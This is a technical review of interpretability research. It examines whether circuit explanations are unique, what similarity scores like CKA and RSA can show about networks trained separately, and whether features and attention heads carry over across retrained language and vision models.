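Two accounts of one behaviour can't always be combined. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic functions and searched exhaustively for explanations that pass the field's own tests. Their main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check succeeds. These algorithms produce the same output through different intermediate steps.

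The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, keeping only labels consistent with its activations and those of the neurons feeding into it. They found about 536 valid labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

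They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They tested these assignments of steps to neurons with interchange interventions, copying part of the network's internal state from one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In total, 159 assignments passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

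The number of circuits probably exaggerates the disagreement. A perfect circuit remains perfect if someone adds a connection that makes no difference, so many of the 85 may be near-duplicates. But near-duplicates don't explain why two different algorithms passed in one network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the numbers, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

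Méloux and colleagues point out that, on the pragmatic view, an explanation need not be unique. For researchers who want a unique one, choosing the simplest circuit did not single one out. Identical predictions can determine a network's final representation up to a linear map, but the tests applied to explanations don't guarantee a comparable relation between the explanations that pass them.

### Interchangeable circuits in Pythia

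Exhaustive searches aren't possible in language models, so researchers compare the circuits that search algorithms find. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters continue a repeated sequence, predicting D after A B C D … A B C. They drew the words from four frequency ranges, plus a control that mixed them, and sampled three sets of prompts for each condition. An algorithm called ACDC then produced 75 circuits by removing connections that barely affected the model's output.

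In the largest model, circuits from different frequency ranges shared on average 37% of the connections found in either one, while circuits from the same range shared 39%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search on new prompts.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, they started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one. These additions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own condition. Adding the same number of random connections improved accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In the four larger models, adding the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common connections and the full circuits.

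The internal states were interchangeable too. When Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the state at the last token from one prompt into another, the four larger models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts used equally common words. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that circuits differed in structure but transferred well.

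The full circuits were not perfect substitutes for each other. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on prompts with common words, but circuits found with common words scored 72% on prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. Their method keeps or removes each connection at every token position at once, so they could have missed a difference confined to one position.

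### The many circuits of GPT-2 Small

Mahale reports nearly the opposite for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Of the 15,840 combinations of settings Mahale tried, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median pair of these circuits shared 4% of its connections. A fixed program then generated a short description of each circuit's location and spread. The most common description was distributed and in early layers (41% of circuits), followed by sparse and in late layers (28%).

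| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 Small |
| Main task | Continuing a repeated sequence | Naming the indirect object |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, threshold, wording and sample |
| Average overlap in connections | 37–80% | 14% |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's in the four larger models | From 51% for the smallest to 95% for the largest |
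| Main test of function | Performance on other conditions and swaps of internal states | Agreement on which examples each circuit gets right |

Circuit size explains part of the low overlap. There were 2,492 circuits with 10 connections and 2,067 with 10,000. A 10-connection circuit and a 10,000-connection circuit can't share more than 0.1% of their combined connections, even if the larger contains the smaller.

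Size also distorts the comparison with chance. Across all sizes, random circuits gave different statements in 67.7% of pairs and discovered circuits in 73.2%, which makes the search look worse than chance. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the search does find something real. The result still varies a lot by size. The published counts imply that nearly nine in ten of the remaining disagreements are between ten-connection circuits. From 500 to 2,000 connections, discovered circuits disagreed more often than random ones, mostly because random circuits of 1,000 connections or more involve every component in the network and so all get the same description.

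No single setting accounted for the disagreement. The evaluation metric had the most influence, but 59.4% of pairs still had different statements when it was fixed. Fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference.

Mahale's purpose was to find out whether companies could use circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The proposed filability criterion accepts a statement at tolerance α if

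π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of defensible settings that produce the most common statement. At a tolerance of 0.2 that share must be at least 80%, and here it was 41%. The criterion has the advantage that a regulator needn't decide which settings are correct. But it rewards vagueness, since a statement that every circuit produces passes automatically. Random circuits with 1,000 connections would pass with a perfect score, so the criterion needs a null baseline as well.

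### Agreement beyond chance

The main conflict between the studies is over function. Mahale compared which examples each circuit answered correctly, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but κ was 0.015, so they agreed hardly more than circuits with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

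That conclusion is too strong, because a low κ can have different causes. The smallest circuits were right 51% of the time, about what guessing between the two names would give, so they are not rival explanations of how the network does the task. Just over half of the circuits came from a metric called comprehensiveness, which usually measures the damage from removing a part. Removing a part can cause damage even if that part can't do the task alone. The largest circuits were right 95% of the time, so their low κ means only that their few mistakes fell on different examples.

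The same correction weakens one of the results from Bayat Makou and colleagues. They report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. If two circuits each have accuracy p and their errors are unrelated, they agree on p² + (1 − p)² of examples. The circuits' average accuracies were between 0.88 and 0.96, so unrelated errors would produce agreement of 79–92%, which is about the range reported. Their case depends on the added connections and the swapped states, which Mahale didn't test.

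The two studies are more compatible than their main results suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one main search method and circuits that mostly did the task, while Mahale varied the method and kept many circuits that couldn't do it. Mahale has good evidence that a statement based on one circuit depends heavily on the analyst's settings, but not that GPT-2 identifies indirect objects in many different ways. Mahale also tested only one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M has a published plan but no results yet.

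### Neuron groups with several sufficient parts

Yavuz (2026) tested whether circuits of individual neurons are unique in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a large Qwen model changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz looked for similar effects in three smaller models, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, here Simba. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

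Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so.

Simple addition can explain why two separate sets of neurons each reverse the model's answer, without assuming two mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 5, any six neurons reverse the answer, so either half of the group is enough. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs. Effects in the real groups were roughly additive, and separate subsets that could each reverse the answer appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 but in only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of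 the results, so the exact split is tentative.

When Yavuz rephrased the question, the different subsets ranked almost the same by effect. The 12 neurons reduced the lead by 152–189% on their own questions, but typically by only 9–18% on other questions. A reduction above 100% changes the preferred answer. These groups are therefore fairly specific to a question, although many aren't unique.

### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

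A change in word frequency is mild, since the model can copy rare and common words in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes to four tasks, such as varying the number of people in a sentence or its grammar. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. Their faithfulness score is 1 when a circuit performs as well as the full network and 0 when it does no better than a network with every part ablated.

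Across three models and 136 pairs of task variants, each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. In a Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Transfer in one direction can mean that one mechanism includes the other or that they partly overlap. Failure in both directions is better evidence of different mechanisms, but it isn't conclusive, because each circuit contained only the highest-scoring 5% of connections and may have left out one that matters more for the other variant.

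Structural overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. It was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither, but there were only seven of these.

### When interchangeability is evidence of one mechanism

The ability of two circuits to replace each other is evidence of one mechanism only if circuits for different mechanisms would fail the same test. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from memory. In six of the ten models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule then transferred almost perfectly, but the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the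 other. This is a good control for the transfer test, although separate mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to tell apart.

The way researchers run a circuit can also make the test too easy, so that an incomplete circuit looks sufficient. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search had removed. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points over running those connections alone.

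Even a circuit that passes a strict performance test on two sets of examples may contain two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit using a mix of addition problems and questions about boxes. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while circuits found for only one of these tasks scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the box circuit.

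Tests that only remove parts can also fail to show that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, much the same parts recurred across examples. But removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With individual neurons the gap was 29.4 points, but few neurons recurred across examples. The search method also affected overlap more than the task did. Circuits found by two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one method for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. High overlap can therefore reflect a shared method or parts that every task needs.

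Comparing with random parts doesn't solve this problem. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero in a model answering questions about capital cities. This cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model needed the neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

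By these standards, the copying circuits in Pythia support one finding about the mechanism. Some attention heads track which token came before each one, and others use this to find the earlier copy of the sequence and predict what followed it. The part of the circuit common to all conditions contains 85–100% of this mechanism. Claims that a particular connection belongs to the circuit need separate support from repeated searches, because 87–93% of the connections specific to one frequency range appeared in only one of three searches. These results don't establish that attention heads keep their roles in a network trained from another seed. For GPT-2, the next step would be to discard the circuits that can't identify the indirect object and test whether the rest can replace each other.

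## What similarity scores between networks can show

Networks from separate training runs have no shared numbering of neurons and no shared axes for their activations. To test whether such networks learned the same thing, researchers often compare whole layers instead of individual features or circuits. They give both networks the same n inputs and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Then they subtract each column's average and reduce the two tables to one similarity score. Every score ignores some differences between the tables, so choosing a score also means choosing which differences don't count against replication.

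### What each score ignores

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defines most of the standard scores. The strictest is soft matching, which pairs neurons that respond alike across the inputs and averages the correlations of the pairs. If one network is wider, soft matching can split a neuron's weight among several partners. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection R that makes XR as close as possible to Y, while linear regression allows any linear map. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the mean canonical correlation that Nielsen and colleagues used.

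Centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't fit a map at all. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. An equivalent definition is the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list how similar each pair of inputs is in each network. Rotating a network's activations leaves its list unchanged, so CKA doesn't change either. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap keeps only the closest pairs. For each input it finds the k nearest other inputs in each network, and the score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

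Model stitching tests function more directly. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a small trained layer, usually a linear map with an offset. The score is the combined network's performance.

| Method | What it ignores | View of replication it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | Reordering of neurons | The same parts return one for one |
| Procrustes | Rotations and reflections | Agreement up to a rotation |
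| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling | Agreement up to a rotation and a change of scale |
| RSA | The same, if it uses ordinary distances; with rank correlation, also any distortion that keeps the order of all distances | Agreement on distances, or on their order |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Agreement up to a linear map |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map of the predicting activations, and anything extra they contain | Agreement up to a linear map, if it works in both directions |
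| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that leaves each input's k nearest neighbours the same | Agreement on neighbourhoods |
| Stitching | Whatever the added layer can undo or the later layers don't use | Equal prediction on a task |

Wu and colleagues tested how well similarity scores separate 35 vision models into families that share an architecture and training method. For each score, they subtracted the average similarity between families from the average similarity within families, then divided the difference by the typical spread. RSA reached 3.95, linear CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59, while linear regression separated the families less well. This is a good reason to prefer a stricter score for telling designs apart. But a researcher who asks whether a finding holds across architectures may want to ignore the differences that separate the families.

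### Scores for unrelated networks

Most of these scores are above zero even for networks with nothing in common. Suppose X and Y contain independent Gaussian numbers with variance one, in n rows and d columns. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n random products, so its square averages n and the numerator of CKA is about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are each about n, and the squares of the other entries average n. That gives

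‖XᵀX‖² ≈ dn² + d²n = nd(n + d)

and the same for Y, so

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

Two unrelated representations with 1,000 dimensions each have a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 on 10,000 inputs. This baseline rises with width, so two large models can have a higher CKA than two small ones even if neither pair shares anything.

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the baseline. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average over random pairings of the inputs as √(p·p′)/(n − 1), where p and p′ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two networks and n is the number of inputs. If both networks have 1,000 neurons but an effective dimension of only 50, the baseline at 1,000 inputs is about 0.05. Debiased CKA has a baseline of zero at any width. The baseline for nearest-neighbour overlap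 also doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, or about 0.01 with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Depth adds a second problem. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best score, and deeper networks get more chances at a high one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for width and depth together:

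1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each row is paired with the wrong input. Use the same shuffle at every layer and keep the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

After calibration, an observed score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.10. Gröger and colleagues tested the method on unrelated random data. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, while the calibrated score stayed flat. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation.

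### What is left of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections matter most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learned from text and another from images. The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. Vision models processed the images, language models processed the captions, and better language models had representations more like those of the vision models.

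Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how far apart they are. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so even nearby inputs don't seem to be at matching distances.

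Shi and colleagues object that calibration can erase a real trend. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small pair of models has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger pair scores 0.55, but one of its layers has a high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.40. Its calibrated score is 0.25, so calibration has reversed the trend, even if chance agreement at the larger pair's best-matching layers is low. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either in the middle or at the end, the trend with language-model size kept its sign after calibration. Gröger and colleagues are right that the original CKA trend was poor evidence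 of global convergence, but their results don't show that global convergence is absent.

The comparison between CKA and neighbour overlap also changes two things at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a follow-up from September 2026, try to separate these. Their global score uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. It was above chance for all 204 pairs and, like neighbour overlap, generally grew with model size. They then gave each shared link or neighbour the weight

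exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ)

where D and D′ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ now sets the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. The average local score fell to 39% of its unweighted value at that tolerance and to 6% at 0.01, and the global score fell about as much. A stricter weight has to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the increase with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations between inputs at both scales, and much less on distances.

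The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weak. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise adding that link and removing a longer one would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were these nearest-neighbour links, so the tree score mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict, but had no established trend with size.

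Even the local result depends on the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in increasingly large collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model, the overlap among 10 neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photo of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection, the score was stable as the collection grew.

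Shi and colleagues point out that keeping k fixed while adding inputs compares the networks at ever shorter distances, so part of the fall is a change of scale. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed much more alike in the same test, so scale can't explain all of it. Vision and language models seem to share real but coarse structure, and that similarity may have stopped growing. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from older language models predicted newer models' alignment with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing the average.

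CKA can also hide this coarseness. A shared direction with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much, so a few high-variance directions can dominate the score. On photographs with long captions, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with each other when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as much when measured by RSA with rank correlation.

There is a theoretical reason why networks might agree on neighbours but not on distances. Shi and colleagues analyse two idealised learners that pull related inputs together under different training objectives. Where the first puts two inputs at a squared distance D, the second puts them at

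2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant in the training setup. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 1.26 and 1.96. The order survives, so with enough data the learners agree exactly on neighbours and spanning trees, while CKA stays below 1 however much more data they get. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in this idealised setting, but several failed in trained networks that don't meet the theorem's conditions.

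### The same readout from different neurons

The distance-based scores have a further limit that calibration can't fix. Suppose one network has a neuron a that responds to sevens and a neuron b that responds to ones, while another has neurons with activity (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The second pair is a rotation of the first, so CKA and Procrustes give a perfect score, even though only the first network has a neuron for sevens.

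In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits. They produced a difference of this kind by training some of the networks with an extra loss that pushed each hidden neuron to specialise in one digit. Both versions were about 98.5% accurate. They then described each neuron by its responses to the images and examined whether the neurons formed separate clusters or a continuum. Their score, based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, compares networks by the pattern of distances between their neurons. All figures in the table measure similarity to ordinary networks, averaged over 20 seeds.

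| Score | Ordinary training | Training for specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the first three differences was statistically significant. The specialised networks did use more separate pathways for different digits, and were somewhat less accurate on heavily blurred images (28% compared with 32%). The fall in the last row was expected because the extra loss trained directly for clusters. The experiment shows that the usual scores can stay the same through a large, deliberate change in what individual neurons do. That insensitivity is a defect if the claim is about neurons or circuits, but not if it is about what a later layer could read from the activations.

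### Usable information and stitching

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give these scores a common interpretation. Usable information is whatever a chosen family of predictors, such as linear maps, can extract from a representation. Two representations are equivalent for a task if neither offers such predictors anything about the answer that the other lacks. For the representations themselves, the score in one direction is

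1 − (smallest prediction error) / (variance of Y)

where the family is allowed to predict Y from X. The overall score is the lower of the two directions. A more flexible family can only raise it, so two networks can be far apart under rotations and nearly identical under general linear maps.

Across thousands of comparisons between layers of vision models, linear CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (0.91) closely followed this score when the family was rotations with rescaling. Stitching fits the same scheme, because the rise in loss when the first network's stitched activations replace the second network's own measures the usable information about the task that the first network lacks. Stitching has to work in both directions, because a layer's input can always be stitched into its output by using the layer itself as the stitch, but the reverse fails if the layer discarded information.

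Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations can be converted into each other without loss, they work equally well for every task that depends only on the input. But equal performance on one task does not show that two representations can be converted this way, because they can differ in everything irrelevant to that task. In the experiments, stitching often worked when the representations were quite dissimilar. A similarity score just below 1 does not guarantee equal performance, because the task may depend on a direction with little variance. Stitching almost always succeeded when similarity was close to 1, but the tests covered only supervised vision models and compared only networks with similar architectures.

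Successful stitching may also be weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on images in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. This network did barely better than chance on ordinary images. They then stitched its early layers into a network that had learned to recognise the objects themselves, and tested the combined network on images with the added pixels. Standard stitching gave the two networks a high similarity score in the deep layers. Both networks had already encoded the class, such as "cat", by that depth, so the stitching layer only had to translate one code into the other.

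Their alternative starts from random noise and adjusts it until the first network represents it almost exactly like a real image. They train the added layer on these artificial images, with the second network's responses to them as the target. If the two networks rely on the same cues, those responses resemble the second network's responses to the real images, and the added layer learns a useful translation. Otherwise, the responses differ and the layer learns a poor one. Under this test, similarity to the pixel-reading network quickly dropped to chance, while networks that differed only in their seed retained more similarity. No independent measure of true functional similarity exists to check the new score against, and all the tests used image classifiers. Still, the pixel case is good evidence that stitching can replicate the finding that a layer contains the class without replicating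 how the network identified it.

### Whether hard tasks force networks to agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of similarity score matters little once the task is hard enough. They reason that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them with no unnecessary parts must be alike. They prove that when two such networks match linearly, which they call weak alignment, their individual neurons also match up to rescaling, which they call strong alignment.

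The proof relies on the neurons' activation function, ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. A neuron's response therefore has a kink where its input crosses zero, and an invertible linear map can't remove that kink or move it to other inputs. If two networks match linearly at one layer and again at the next, every kink that matters in the first network must also appear in the second, and the neurons that produce them must match. If m is the smallest number of neurons the layer needs to reach a given loss on the task, and d is the number it has, then at least a fraction m/d of the neurons match. For a task that needs 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 60% match.

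A second theorem assumes a linear match only at the last layer compared. If the networks are minimal, meaning that no neuron is redundant, then the earlier layers also match neuron by neuron for all but exceptional parameter values.

Each assumption is hard to meet. Few trained networks are likely to be minimal, and Yamins and Nayebi leave checking this, and whether training avoids the exceptional cases, to future work. Networks also never match exactly. The theorem for approximate matches allows the error to grow with each layer back. If it can double each time, the squared error can grow about a thousandfold over five layers. The linear match at the end is also an assumption, since Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee one.

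The evidence Yamins and Nayebi cite is also mixed. In image networks trained from different seeds, activations nearly matched under a linear map before each ReLU, matched much less well after it, and nearly matched again at the next layer. They take this recovery as a sign that the task repeatedly makes the networks similar. But ReLU would preserve the match if each neuron were a positive multiple of its partner, so the drop after ReLU suggests that the neurons correspond only partly.

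The digit networks of Bertram and colleagues don't contradict the theorem, because recognising digits is easy enough to allow many different solutions. In a transformer, the theory predicts matching neurons in the feed-forward blocks and matching attention heads. For the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, it predicts only a linear match, not matching axes. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, where the theorem gives no reason to expect the same directions in two networks.

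Strong alignment also does not guarantee a high CKA. A network with two independent neurons of equal variance contains the same two kinds of neuron as a network with nine copies of the first and one of the second, but their linear CKA is 10/√(82 × 2), or 0.78. Yamins and Nayebi show that removing such redundancy before the comparison can make RSA and CKA agree with the match between neurons.

### What a high score can replicate

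A high similarity score supports claims about the properties two networks must share to get that score, on inputs like those tested. High neighbour overlap can replicate the finding that a layer groups legal texts together. A regression that predicts each network's activations well from the other's can replicate findings about most of what a linear classifier can read from them. Soft matching is the relevant test for claims about individual neurons.

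Claims about single features need separate evidence, because a similarity score averages over many features and can stay high when one is missing. Suppose a layer represents 100 independent features of equal variance at right angles, and a second network has 99 of them. With many inputs, the linear CKA between them is √0.99, or about 0.995, despite the missing feature. To replicate a claim about a particular feature, a researcher has to look for that feature in the second network and test its effect.

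Similarity scores are even less able to show that two networks share circuits. A score compares the activations of two layers, and two networks can compute the same activations by different steps.

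## Whether findings carry over to independently trained networks

Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis in 2020. It concerns particular parts of a network, whereas the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns the overall arrangement of inputs. The strong form is that networks trained on similar tasks all learn the same features and circuits. The weak form is that they draw on a common, limited stock of features and circuits, but each may learn a different selection. The small networks that combine shuffles fit the weak form, since they use the same kind of representation but don't all learn the same ones.

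If the strong form is true, a feature's absence from a retrained network counts against the original finding. If only the weak form is true, some absences are normal, and researchers need to examine many networks to find out how often the feature appears.

### From matched neurons to matched features

The first comparisons of independently trained networks matched individual neurons. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained image networks from different random seeds and paired neurons whose activity correlated across the same images. Some neurons had close counterparts and others had none, though groups of neurons could span similar subspaces even when the individual neurons differed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues computed correlations between every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different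 seeds. They found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) compares BERT models trained from different random seeds through their shared vocabulary. The method turns each network's weights into scores over tokens, correlates the scores and pairs the layers one to one. The result suggests that corresponding layers have similar functions, but it doesn't identify shared features.

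SAEs allowed researchers to compare features instead. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, paired features from related models, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, by the correlation of their activity. They then used a form of canonical correlation analysis to test whether the paired directions were arranged similarly in the two models. For 228 features related to time, the score was 0.59, compared with 0.05 for shuffled pairs. A score based on distances between features was generally much lower.

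Lan and colleagues paired features by their activity and scored the pairs using the features' directions, so the pairing didn't guarantee a high score. However, before scoring, they discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, or that shared no keywords, and this raised the scores considerably. They claim only weak universality, and their results support this claim for some groups of features but not for whole dictionaries.

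Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, separated the effect of retraining the SAE from the effect of changing the network. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and recorded each feature's activity on a million tokens. For each feature, they found the highest correlation with any feature in each comparison set of SAEs. One comparison set was trained on Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

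| Second set of SAEs | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia network, new SAE seed | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained from another network seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAE of the same size and sparsity | Below 0.2 |

Changing only the SAE's seed produced about three-fifths of the gap between Mamba's score and a perfect 1. A missing match between two networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks differ, because a second SAE on the first network might have missed the same feature. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than it appears in the table, since Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so had twice as many candidates for the best match.

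These results are good evidence that many features in the two networks respond to the same text, but they don't show that the features have the same effect. Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba continues repeated sequences with a circuit much like the one in transformers, but often stores information about a token at the next token's position. A researcher who edited Mamba at the position where edits work in a transformer could therefore miss the mechanism.

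### Attention heads across retrained models

Circuits in transformers often depend on particular attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that token and the ones before it, and copies information from them in those proportions. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads by these weights. The weights refer to tokens, so the comparison doesn't require the networks to have the same internal axes. They studied 26 designs, training 50 networks for each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 for each 12-layer design the size of GPT-2 Small. They computed a head's stability as follows:

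1. Take the table of the head's attention weights on one prompt, and compute its cosine similarity with the table of each head in the same layer of another network.
2. Average each of these similarities over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with the other networks and average the results.

In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the output. The dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing heads to be matched across layers raised the scores only slightly, and middle-layer heads were more likely than other heads to have their best match in a neighbouring layer.

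The scores have no null baseline, and chance similarity could be high. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far and another looks only at the current token. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√(Hₙ / n), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although the heads do quite different things. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and part of that drop could simply be a falling baseline.

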